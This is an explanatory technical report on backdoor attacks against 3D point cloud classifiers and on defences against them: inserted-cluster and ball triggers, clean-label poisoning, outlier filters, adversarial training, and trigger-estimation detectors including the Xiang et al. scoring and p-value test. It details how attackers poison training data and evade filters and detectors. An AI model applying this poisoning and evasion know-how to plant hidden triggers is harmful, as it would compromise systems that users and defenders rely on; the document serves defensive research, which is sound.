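By the critical-point theorem, every cloud X has a region N_X where points can be added without changing the network's scores. If the whole trigger V lay inside N_X, X and X ∪ V would get identical scores. The network could not learn to tell them apart, and max pooling would pass no gradient to the trigger points.

The location search rules out this case for the surrogate, because a point that raises an object's target-class probability must lie outside that object's N_X. Many random locations in the empty space around an object also lie outside its N_X, which would explain why some of the 50 random attacks worked well.

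In the earlier example of points on a line, h(x) = (x, −x), and the object {1, 2, 5} has the global feature (5, −1). Suppose no object in the source class extends beyond 5, and the attacker adds a cluster at 7.9, 8 and 8.1. The global feature becomes (8.1, −1). Training on a few such clouds with the label t leads γ to learn a rule such as "t if the first channel exceeds 7". The rule does not reduce accuracy on clean objects of this class, because none of them reaches 7. It still applies if the cluster's points move slightly or some are deleted, since one point near 8 is enough to set the maximum.

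In a real PointNet, h also changes during training, so some channels can become more sensitive to the region around c. Xiang and colleagues ran one poisoned sample from each of the 36 attacks through the corresponding backdoored PointNet, and in every sample some trigger points were critical points. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*. Their saliency map marked the 40 points with the most influence on a backdoored classifier's decision, and the inserted ball stood out clearly.

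Resistance to evasion does not protect a classifier against these backdoors. Evasion attacks transfer poorly because separately trained networks have different critical points, but every network trained on the poisoned data learns to treat the attacker's points as critical. Max pooling also helps the attacker, because the object's thousand other points cannot dilute a maximum set by the trigger. Averaging over all the points would weaken the trigger's effect.

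PointCert's proof also holds for a backdoored classifier, and the limit of 50 changed points in its ModelNet40 test would cover a cluster of 32. However, the certified accuracy in that test is for a classifier trained on clean data, and an attacker can use a cluster of more than 50 points.

### PointBA's inserted ball

In *PointBA*, Li and colleagues use a similar trigger, which they call an interaction trigger. They scale each object to fit a unit cube and put a ball of radius 0.05 in one corner. The ball's points replace up to 5% of the object's points, so the total stays the same. The poisoned samples come from every class except the target class.

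The attack succeeded on 97.0% to 100% of test objects across four architectures and the datasets ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart, the last of which has 16 object categories. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. The attack still worked when the ball's size and position varied at random. Li and colleagues report comparable results for a single-point trigger, as expected from the account of critical points.

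Li and colleagues did not optimise the ball's location, but they poisoned 5% of the training set, or about 490 ModelNet40 samples, compared with 15 for Xiang and colleagues. Location probably matters less with that many examples, because the victim can learn a trigger almost anywhere outside the object. Searching for a good location is most useful to an attacker who can contribute only a few samples.

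Anyone who inspected the poisoned samples would find chairs labelled as toilets, so Li and colleagues also designed a clean-label version, in which the attacker adds the ball only to objects already in the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Because these objects are easy to classify without the ball, ordinary training does little to make the network rely on it. The attacker therefore makes them harder to classify by rotating each one by up to 25°, choosing the angle that moves its features furthest from those of its class.

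The clean-label attack is much weaker, with success rates of 47% to 83%. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the ball alone had a success rate of 23.8%, random rotations raised this to 40.2%, and the optimised angles raised it to 53.8%. The rate varied with the target class, from 23.1% for bathtubs to 64.5% for chairs.

### Subsampling, augmentation and outlier filters

Random subsampling hardly affects the trigger. Xiang and colleagues kept a random 1,024 of the roughly 2,048 points in each ModelNet40 cloud, and the success rates above already include this step. Each trigger point has about a one-half chance of being kept, so even a cluster of five points is lost entirely in about 3% (0.5⁵) of cases. Feng and colleagues added random rotation, scaling, shifting, noise and deletion of up to 20% of the points to the training of PointNet++, one at a time, and the ball's success rate stayed above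 98% each time.

Outlier filters are more effective, but published results conflict. Li and colleagues found that DUP-Net's filter had almost no effect on their ball-shaped trigger. Xiang and colleagues used a version of the same filter, which compares each point with its two nearest neighbours, and found that it stopped only the evenly spaced sphere. Their version deletes both isolated points and points that are unusually close together, and the evenly spaced points were probably too dense. Matching the trigger's density to the object's prevented this, and the three matched shapes kept a success rate of at least 80% in every attack.

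A cluster can also be too small to get past this filter. With five trigger points, the chance that fewer than three remain after subsampling is (1 + 5 + 10)/32, or one half, and those that remain then look isolated because each has fewer than two near neighbours. With 15 or more trigger points, the attack's success rate with the filter was above 80% for all three class pairs in this test.

Two later studies, *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) and one by Feng and colleagues, report much larger drops. Both propose their own triggers and compare them with the inserted ball.

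| Test | Trigger points | Neighbours compared | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, random sphere, PointNet | 32, about 16 after subsampling | 2 | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Feng and colleagues, ball, PointNet++ | about 31 | 60 | 98.9% | 46.5% |
| Gao, Bai and colleagues, ball, PointNet++ on ModelNet10 | about 10 | 30 | 100% | 17.2% |

The number of neighbours probably explains most of the disagreement. If a cluster has more points than the number of neighbours the filter checks, every neighbour of a trigger point can be another trigger point, and the cluster looks like ordinary surface. With 30 neighbours and a cluster of ten, at least 21 of a trigger point's neighbours must belong to the object, so the gap between object and cluster raises its average distance to its neighbours. An attacker could use a larger cluster, but it would be easier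 to notice.

The timing of the filter also matters. The other two filtered only at test time, while Gao, Bai and colleagues filtered the training data, which can prevent the network from learning the trigger. Their filter always deletes the 100 most isolated points, and clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 84.4%. When they combined it with random rotation on ModelNet40, the ball's success rate was 8% to 26% on four architectures. A defender who can accept some loss of accuracy therefore has a workable defence against small inserted clusters. *Information Blackhole* (2026) also describes inserted clusters as vulnerable to preprocessing and augmentation.

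People can also see the ball. In each of the two later studies, 20 participants rated how likely it was that someone had modified a cloud, and clouds with the ball averaged about 4.8 out of 5. This matters if an attacker's samples must pass a human check. Visibility matters less if the cluster looks like a plausible object in a street scene, but neither study tested such clusters.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

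Most evidence on how adversarial training affects backdoors comes from experiments on images, and the results depend on the kind of attack used in training.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training makes backdoors worse. They poisoned 5% of the training set by adding a small patch to images in the target class, without changing any labels. They then trained one network normally and another on images altered by an attack that could change each pixel only up to a fixed limit.

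| Dataset | Accuracy under evasion, ordinary training | Accuracy under evasion, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the effect of small changes, had the same side effect, raising backdoor success on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

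Weng and colleagues explain this by the features that each network uses. Ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network depends more on features that survive perturbation, such as a solid patch that always appears with the same label. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They also tested a trigger that only removed the blue channel from a few pixels, which they consider a non-robust feature, and its effectiveness on CIFAR-10 still rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

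Their backdoors were all clean-label, which limits the conclusion. In its published meta-review, NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected to the idea of a general trade-off. It interpreted the results more narrowly, as evidence that robust networks use different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that agree with the label.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with several kinds and strengths of training attack. When the training attack could change each pixel only up to a limit, a patch backdoor became more effective as the limit rose, and it still succeeded every time at 12/255. At 16/255 its success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, cut the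 patch's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, with clean accuracy at 84.2%.

The results were reversed for a faint pattern blended over the whole image. Spatial training did not work well, while training with a small per-pixel limit (4/255) cut the success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. Adversarial training seems to help when its perturbations can distort the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger becomes one of the few reliable features left. Combining both kinds of training cut the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%.

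Two studies found different effects of adversarial training on backdoors. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), adversarial training kept backdoor success at 5% or lower at every level of poisoning tested, while ordinary training gave 100%. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training did not reduce the success of a backdoor called Grond in three image networks, although it made them more robust to evasion. Grond's trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation spread over the image.

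There is much less evidence for point clouds. Xiang et al., Li et al., Gao, Bai et al., and Feng et al. tested filters or augmentations, but none of them trained the victim on adversarial clouds. The image results still suggest what to expect. Standard adversarial training for point clouds shifts each point by up to about 0.05. This would barely move an inserted cluster, and the experiments on shape and random position indicate that such small changes do not affect the victim's response. Adversarial training would also move the trigger points in the poisoned samples, which could teach the network to respond to a wider region around c.

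Training on clouds with added clusters would be more likely to help. The training data would then include thousands of clean, correctly labelled objects with extra points in many locations, including near c. Because these would far outnumber the 15 poisoned samples, training would strongly favour ignoring the cluster. The main doubts are whether the attack used in training would place clusters close enough to c, and how much the defence would reduce clean accuracy.

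## Trigger estimation and the effect of robustness on it

Someone who receives a finished classifier cannot filter its training data, but can use trigger estimation to check the classifier for a backdoor with only a few clean samples. Papers also call this reverse engineering or trigger inversion. For each pair of classes, the defender searches for the smallest common change that sends most samples of one class to the other. If one of these changes is abnormally small, an attacker probably planted it.

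Researchers first developed trigger estimation for images. Point clouds need a different search method. One team designed such a method and argues that the robustness of point cloud classifiers makes trigger estimation harder.

### Trigger estimation on images

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Making a clean classifier label images of every other class as class t normally takes a large change to the images. If the classifier has a backdoor for t, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

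Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible target class t. It looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ of new colours. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

so a pixel with m = 0 keeps its colour and a pixel with m = 1 takes its colour from the pattern. The search minimises

loss( f(x′), t ) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.

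The defender then compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose five classes need masks of size 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 7.4. The mask of size 20 is 80 below the median, or about 10.8 times 7.4. The method flags any class whose mask is more than 2 times 7.4 below the median.

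Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 people, however, the method wrongly flagged 23 classes in addition to the true target class.

The estimated triggers were smaller than the real ones, sometimes by a factor of ten:

| Backdoored network | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the estimated trigger |
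|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger on 7% of the image | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger on 7% of the image | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the last two rows, the estimated trigger also looked different from the attacker's and appeared in another part of the image. Trigger estimation finds the smallest change that activates the backdoor, which may not be the change the attacker used.

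Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. An attacker can restrict it to one source class, as in the attack that turns chairs into toilets. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, therefore search every pair of source class s and target class t separately. For each pair, they look for the smallest perturbation v such that

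the share of images x from class s with f(x + v) = t is at least π,

where π is a high fraction such as 0.8. The search starts at v = 0 and follows the gradient of the average probability of t until it reaches this share. A classifier with K classes has K(K − 1) pairs. If one of them needs a far smaller perturbation than the rest, the defender concludes that the classifier has a backdoor.

This comparison works only if most searches return something to compare. Searches on images usually can, because clean image classifiers are vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a classifier on most inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one for each of six networks, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Depending on the network, the perturbation changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of photographs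 not used to compute it. The new label could be any wrong one, so these results do not prove that a small perturbation exists for every class pair. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis also limit the size of v, and stop the search at that limit if it has not reached π.

### Why the image search does not work on sets of points

A universal perturbation, which is added unchanged to every input, is well defined for images of one size because they share a grid. Point clouds have no such grid. *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes* (Rampini, Pestarini et al., 2021) explains that adding one cloud's perturbation P to a second cloud makes sense only if the points of both come in the same order, or if someone has matched each point of one cloud to a point of the other. If P lifts the seventh point by 0.1, that point may be on a leg of one chair and on the back of another. Reordering the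 points in a single chair's file would also change which part moves, although the object stays the same.

Rampini and colleagues get around this by changing a different description of the shape, the first eigenvalues (typically 60) of its Laplace–Beltrami operator. These resemble the frequencies at which a drum of that shape would sound, and they do not depend on the order of the points or on the object's position. The attack searches for one list of relative eigenvalue changes that fits many shapes, together with a smooth deformation of each shape that produces those changes and fools the classifier. For 15 shapes, this takes about an hour.

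The result is universal only at the level of the eigenvalues. The points of each shape move differently, and each new shape needs its own optimisation to find the deformation. An attacker can give a pedestrian a ball to carry but could not attach such a deformation to an arbitrary object, so the deformation is a poor model for the triggers that a defender of point cloud classifiers is likely to face.

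Added points avoid the matching problem, because the union X ∪ V is defined for any cloud X and any set of new points V. But a search for added points cannot reuse the image method's mask, since a point cloud has no pixels to cover. It also needs another measure of size, because a single extra point has no size to minimise. The search is also unbounded, unlike a search over pixel values, because a point can go anywhere in space.

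### The search for one common point

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, measure how near the added point is to the objects. The same five researchers had designed the attack with inserted clusters. For a source class s and a target class t, the defender looks for the location c that minimises

the sum over X of d(c, X),

subject to

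the share of clouds X with f(X ∪ {c}) = t being at least π.

X ranges over the defender's clean clouds from class s, d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of X, and π is 0.9. In the experiments, the defender had ten clean clouds per class, so one point at c had to change the label of at least nine of them.

As in the attacker's search for a location, one point represents the whole cluster. The defender's condition is much stricter, because the point must change nearly every label on the classifier under test, whereas the attacker's only had to move a surrogate's output towards the target class. If an attacker has planted a backdoor for s and t, a location that meets this condition should exist close to the objects, because training on the poisoned samples created it.

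The search may return a different location from the attacker's, as with images. In the earlier example on a line, the attacker put a cluster near 8, and the network learned to predict t for any cloud with a point beyond 7. A perfect search would return a location just above 7, which is about 2 away from the object, while the attacker's cluster was about 3 away.

### The argument from robustness

Xiang and colleagues do not run this search for every class pair. Their reasoning has four steps:

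1. Point cloud classifiers are generally robust to adversarial changes.
2. For many class pairs, there is therefore no location near the source class where one added point would send 90% of the samples to the target class.
3. A search over all class pairs will fail on these pairs or return distant points.
4. The defender should instead run one search per source class, accept any wrong label, and let the samples vote for a target class.

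The sources that Xiang and colleagues cite for the robustness of these classifiers do not support such a general claim. One is the original PointNet paper, which tested only random damage. In the other, Xiang, Qi and Li point out that the PointNet paper did not study adversarial manipulation, and their own attacks with shifted or scattered points always succeeded.

The argument requires only a much narrower kind of robustness. Adding a single point close to the objects, in the same position for all of them, must not make the classifier predict one particular wrong class. A classifier can have this property and still be vulnerable to attacks that choose many points separately for each object.

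An attack that moves a single point shows how much these restrictions matter. In one test in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, it succeeded on 98.7% of objects. But the attack chose a different point and destination for each object, and it moved the points relatively far, so outlier filters could easily remove them. Moving a critical point also removes it from its original position, which adding a point cannot do.

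Results for single clusters are more relevant to the argument. At the same distances, a common location can't fool the classifier on more objects than locations chosen separately for each object, so the success rate of the separate attacks is an upper bound. With one cluster per object, Xiang, Qi and Li almost never succeeded on the hardest class pair, far short of the 90% that the defender's search requires, although a better search for each object's cluster might have succeeded more often.

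The most direct evidence comes from the search Xiang and colleagues ran to place their trigger. The more they required the added point to raise the probability of "toilet", the further it had to be from the chairs. Changing 90% of the labels is an even stronger requirement, so a clean classifier probably has no nearby location that does this for chairs and toilets. However, this evidence covers only one class pair and one small surrogate network, and neither paper reports how many of the 1,560 class pairs in ModelNet40 have no nearby location.

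In the detection paper, Xiang and colleagues also found that, for some source classes in clean classifiers, a single point at a nearby location changes most labels to a common class. They call this an intrinsic backdoor. Robustness to a common point therefore varies a great deal between classes, and many class pairs, but not all, lack such a location.

A pairwise search may still be useful when many pairs have no solution. A defender could treat "nothing found within the limit" as the expected result for a clean pair and look for the few pairs where the search succeeds. However, the defender cannot tell whether a failed search means that no location exists or that the search got stuck. Statistical tests of the kind that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis use also need a spread of ordinary values for comparison, which many identical failures cannot provide.

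### One search per source class

Xiang and colleagues make the search easier by accepting any wrong label. For source class s, they minimise

the sum over X of [ h(s | X ∪ {c}) − the largest h(k | X ∪ {c}) over all k ≠ s ] + λ · the sum over X of d(c, X),

where h(k | X) is the classifier's score for class k before the last step turns scores into probabilities. The bracket is positive as long as the classifier prefers the true class s and negative once another class leads. Unlike the gap that Xiang, Qi and Li use in their attack, it does not stop at zero. A cloud that already has a wrong label therefore keeps pulling on c, and may outweigh a cloud that the search has not yet changed.

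The weight λ controls how much the distance matters, and the program adjusts it after every step:

1. Move c one step down the gradient of the loss.
2. Count the share of clouds that the classifier no longer assigns to s.
3. If the share is at least 0.9, multiply λ by 1.5 so that the next steps pull c towards the objects. Save c if it is the closest successful location so far.
4. If the share is below 0.9, divide λ by 1.5 so that the next steps concentrate on changing labels.

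λ starts at 0.00001, so distance hardly matters at first. After 29 successful steps in a row, λ exceeds 1. The search then tends to cross back and forth over the boundary where nine of the ten clouds have a wrong label, and each crossing is a chance to save a closer location. Xiang and colleagues run 3,000 steps from each of ten random starting positions and keep the best result. If no step meets the condition, the program saves no location.

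The program then adds a point at the saved location to each of the ten clouds and takes the most common predicted label as the estimated target class. If the classifier labels six chairs as toilets, three as stools and one as a chair, the estimate is "toilet".

The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give some reason to expect a clear winner in the vote. They could also lead to any wrong label, yet they sent most images to a few dominant classes. Those results are for images, though, and the vote does not require a majority. Four samples classified as toilets, three as stools and two as sofas would also pass the 90% condition, although no class received half of the samples.

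Accepting any wrong label also changes which location the search finds. Every location that sends 90% of the samples to one class t also sends 90% of them to some wrong class. The closest location in the untargeted search is therefore at least as close as the closest location for any single target:

r(s) ≤ the minimum over t of r(s, t),

where r stands for the smallest total distance in each search. This makes the search easier, because more locations meet the condition. But a location that scatters the samples over several classes may be closer than the planted trigger, and the search would then return it and miss the backdoor. A pairwise search would still find the trigger, provided it did not get stuck.

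ModelNet40 has 40 classes, so the method runs 40 searches instead of the 40 × 39 = 1,560 needed to cover all ordered pairs of classes. With ten starts of 3,000 steps each, that is 1.2 million gradient steps instead of 46.8 million. The method also runs a separate search for each of the 400 clean clouds, to help recognise intrinsic backdoors. Each of these searches processes one cloud per step instead of ten, so with the same number of starts they double the total work, to about a twentieth of the pairwise total.

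Searching once per target class, as Neural Cleanse does, would also take 40 searches, but each search would need to find one location that sends clouds from all other classes to the target class t. A backdoor with a single source class may have no such location, and a point that is outside every chair may lie on the surface of a wardrobe.

### A perfectly robust classifier and a very fragile one

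Robustness can make trigger estimation more reliable. In a hypothetical classifier, no single point near an object changes its label, except where an attacker has planted a backdoor. Any nearby trigger that a defender finds must then be a backdoor, since clean class pairs do not have one.

Finding the backdoor may be very difficult, though. If a basic PointNet, without alignment networks, is robust because points near the objects never set the maximum in any channel, then moving c slightly within such a region does not change any score. The gradient there is zero and contains no information about where the backdoor is. In the example on the line, a search that starts at 3, between the object's points at 1 and 5, has no gradient to direct it towards 7.

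Adjusting λ makes this worse. All the clean clouds still have their correct labels, so the program keeps dividing λ by 1.5, and the distance term shrinks too. With the published settings, c would move less than 0.00003 in total, however many steps the program takes.

Using more starting positions makes the search more likely to find the planted location. If 5% of starting positions led to it, ten starts would find it about 40% of the time, and a hundred would find it more than 99% of the time. Xiang and colleagues draw the starting positions from a normal distribution around the origin, which puts about 80% of them outside a sphere of radius 1. Points far from an object are more likely to set a maximum in some channel, so many real searches will begin with a usable gradient.

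In the second classifier, adding one point near an object can change the prediction from any class to any other, so the search easily finds a trigger for every class pair. This gives almost no evidence about whether the classifier was attacked, because clean pairs have triggers just as close to the objects as the planted one.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose half of the classifiers a defender receives have a backdoor. Among robust classifiers, the search finds a nearby trigger in 60% of the backdoored ones and 1% of the clean ones. Among fragile classifiers, it finds one in all of the backdoored ones and 95% of the clean ones.

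| Kind of classifier | Chance of a backdoor if the search finds a nearby trigger | Chance of a backdoor if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 98% | 29% |
| Fragile | 51% | 0% |

Robustness can make the search for a trigger harder, but it also makes a successful search more informative. When a classifier is fragile, the search nearly always succeeds, so finding a trigger leaves the defender about as uncertain as before. Finding one in a robust classifier is strong evidence of a backdoor, though a failed search is only weak evidence that there is none.

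The number of values that the search can choose also matters. A perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, while a single point added to every cloud has three. With so few, it is much harder to fool a clean classifier by accident, but the search also has fewer directions in which to escape from a poor starting position.

### Trigger estimation on images in 2025 and 2026

A problem much like that of the fragile classifier also arises with images. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi et al., 2025) argues that searches over pixels often return adversarial noise instead of a trigger. Such noise also fools clean networks, so it does not help distinguish them from backdoored ones. If the attacker used adversarial training while planting the backdoor, the estimated pattern may even fool a clean network more than the backdoored one.

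DISTIL searches only among patterns that an image generator can produce. It starts from pure noise and uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise over 50 steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the target class t and away from the source class s. DISTIL also adds fresh random noise at every step, because brittle adversarial patterns tend not to survive it. It accepts the final image as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives t a probability of at least 0.95, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

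The defender then judges the candidate trigger by its strength instead of its size. To do this, the defender adds the trigger to new images of class s and computes the average probability of t minus the average probability of s. The classifier's score is the highest value over all class pairs.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on networks from TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors. The table gives the percentage of networks that each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored. K-Arm is an earlier trigger search method that spends most of its computation on the most promising classes.

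| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75.1 | 72.1 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 | 52.9 |
| K-Arm | 91.3 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| DISTIL | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| DISTIL without added noise | 81.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| DISTIL with a pixel search instead of the generator | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
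| Fast DISTIL | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 75.6 |

The generator makes the largest difference. Replacing it with a pixel search lowers DISTIL's score by 23 percentage points in Round 11, while removing the noise lowers it by 3.5. K-Arm does better than DISTIL in three of the six rounds, so DISTIL's advantage depends on the kind of network and attack. DISTIL is much weaker on object detectors, at 63.7%, although the next best method reached only 54.3%.

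Like the point cloud method, Fast DISTIL reduces computation by running one search per class instead of one per class pair. For each target class, it tries only the source class whose average features are least similar. Mirzaei and colleagues say this does not sacrifice accuracy, but in the table accuracy is 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points lower. Fast DISTIL could also miss a backdoor with a single source class if that class is not the least similar one. Chairs and toilets have similar shapes, so a point cloud version of this shortcut might well miss the chair-to-toilet attack. Searching by source class and taking a vote across samples avoids this problem.

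DISTIL works only on images. Point cloud defenders have less need for its main idea, because a trigger made of a single point with three coordinates is already tightly restricted. Its score may be more useful to them, since adding the estimated point to held-out clean clouds would show whether the location works on a class in general or only on the ten clouds used to find it.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that trigger inversion worked acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. On two sets of object detectors, a team from Purdue University reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The report lists the method's main weaknesses as heavy computation, several triggers for the same target class, and triggers that look like ordinary data.

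TrojAI teams could also learn from example networks with and without backdoors. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis consider access to such examples unrealistic in practice, and the point cloud method does not use them.

Every trigger search depends on a guess about the trigger's form. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) found that searches for a fixed pattern of pixels fail to detect triggers such as a change in an image's style. Similarly, a search for one added point would miss a trigger that rotates the whole object. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes backdoors that attackers have designed to evade trigger inversion.

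An attacker who expects a search for nearby points could place the cluster further from the object. Since distance did not weaken the chair-to-toilet backdoor, the attacker would lose little until the cluster fell outside the object's bounding box. The estimated location might then be no closer to the object than the locations estimated for clean classes. Xiang and colleagues tested their detector only against clusters that the attacker had placed as close to the object as possible.

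## Intrinsic backdoors and the test for a planted one

Some clean classifiers have intrinsic backdoors, so finding a trigger close to the objects does not prove that anyone planted it. A defender who flagged every nearby trigger would reject classifiers that nobody had attacked.

### Planted backdoors, intrinsic backdoors and ordinary confusion

An intrinsic backdoor is a small change that, when the same change is applied to every sample of one class, makes a classifier assign most of them to another class, although nobody tampered with the training data. Papers on images usually call it a natural backdoor. At test time it works just like a planted one. The two differ only in origin, which someone with only the finished classifier can't look up.

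*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor without mentioning its origin. The model must be accurate on clean inputs, a fixed transformation must make it classify most samples of one class as another, and people must still recognise the transformed samples as their original class.

An intrinsic backdoor has a particular source class and target class, while a universal perturbation applies to inputs of every class and can lead to any wrong label. The backdoor's trigger may also be plainly visible, whereas a universal perturbation is meant to be hard to notice.

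Ordinary confusion between classes occurs without a trigger, as when a classifier labels some clean desks as tables. An intrinsic backdoor affects desks that the classifier labels correctly until someone adds the trigger point. The two often occur together because both are more likely when classes look alike.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis corrected for confusion between classes in their image detector. If the classifier already labels 10% of the images in class s as t, a perturbation has to change only another 70% to reach a target of 80%, so its measured size is too small. They estimated how large a perturbation would have produced the first 10% and added this to the measured size. The correction does not help with two classes that are very similar but seldom confused, and they acknowledged that such a pair could look just like a planted backdoor. The point cloud detector avoids confusion by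 using only clean clouds that the classifier labels correctly, but similar classes remain a problem for it too.

### Why a mostly robust classifier still causes false alarms

A detector of this kind looks for outliers. Suppose that, for 39 source classes, the closest added point that changes the label of most objects is 0.5 to 0.9 away from them. For desks it is only 0.1 away, because a point in one particular spot makes the classifier label them as tables. Desks then stand out just as an attacked class would. If every class had such a point about 0.1 away, desks would not stand out, so robustness in the other classes makes the exception more conspicuous.

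A single intrinsic backdoor is enough to cause a false alarm, and a classifier with more classes is more likely to contain one. If each of 40 source classes independently had a 2% chance of an intrinsic backdoor, 55% of clean classifiers would have at least one.

Results from the TrojAI programme, which tested detectors mainly on image and language models, suggest that false alarms of this kind are common. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean networks in nine of the first twelve rounds. In some rounds, these networks had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean ones, but the report does not establish that the training caused the errors.

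Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe the opposite effect in *EX-RAY*. The organisers introduced adversarial training in the third round to push classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. The ABS trigger search then produced fewer false alarms than in the second round at the same trigger size, though there were still many. Both findings can be true if adversarial training removes most natural triggers but leaves a few that stand out more.

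### Three measurements of the estimated point

For each source class s, Xiang and colleagues' search returns a point ĉ and an estimated target class. The detector then takes three measurements.

r_s is the average distance from ĉ to the nearest point of each source-class cloud. For most clean classes, a point that changes nearly all the labels has to be far from the clouds, so r_s is large. Both planted and intrinsic backdoors make r_s small.

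**r_t** is the average distance from ĉ to the clean clouds of the estimated target class. Its use rests on a guess about why intrinsic backdoors exist. A point that turns desks into tables because it sits where tables usually have a surface will be close to most tables, so r_t will be small. An attacker's cluster gets its effect from false labels, so it need not lie on the target objects.

**w** measures whether different objects of the class have the same weak spot. For each of the defender's ten clean clouds from class s, the detector searches again for the closest point that changes the classification of that cloud alone to the estimated target class. It computes the cosine of the angle between this point and ĉ, measured from the origin, and averages the ten cosines to get z. If an attacker trained the network to respond to one location, the separate searches should all lead there, making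 z close to 1. An intrinsic backdoor between similar classes may have several weak spots. In one clean PointNet, the points found were all close to their objects but in different places on different objects.

The detector rescales z so that the class with the lowest value gets 0 and the class with the highest gets 1:

w = (z − lowest z) / (highest z − lowest z).

The final score for each source class is

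r = w · r_t / r_s.

A planted backdoor should score high because its point is near the source class, away from the target class, and the same for every object. In the invented example below, z ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 over the 40 classes.

| Quantity | Chairs, planted backdoor | Desks, intrinsic backdoor | Lamps, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| r_t | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
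| z | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| w | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 / r_s | 10 | 10 | 1.25 |
| w / r_s | 9.5 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| r = w · r_t / r_s | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

Distance to the source class alone doesn't separate the chairs from the desks. Adding w lowers the desks' score, but it is still more than five times the lamps' score. Including r_t brings the desks' score below the lamps', and only the chairs stand out.

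The rescaling sets w = 0 for the class with the lowest z, which makes r = 0, so the detector can never flag that class, however close its trigger is. The cosine also does not depend on distance, so two points in the same direction count as identical even if one is ten times further out.

### From the highest score to a p-value

Some class always has the highest score, so the defender needs to know whether it is higher than chance would explain. Xiang and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive values with a long right tail, to the scores of classes that are presumably clean. G(r) is the share of this distribution below r. If K is the number of classes and J the number left out of the fit, the p-value is

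p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K − J).

The exponent accounts for the number of chances. If each clean score has a probability G of staying below r_max, then all K − J of them stay below it with probability G^(K − J), and p is the probability that at least one does not. For K = 40 and J = 1:

- If G = 0.99, then p = 1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.32. A score in the top 1% is unremarkable when there are 39 chances to get one.
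- If G = 0.9999, then p = 1 − 0.9999³⁹ ≈ 0.004, which is strong evidence of an outlier.

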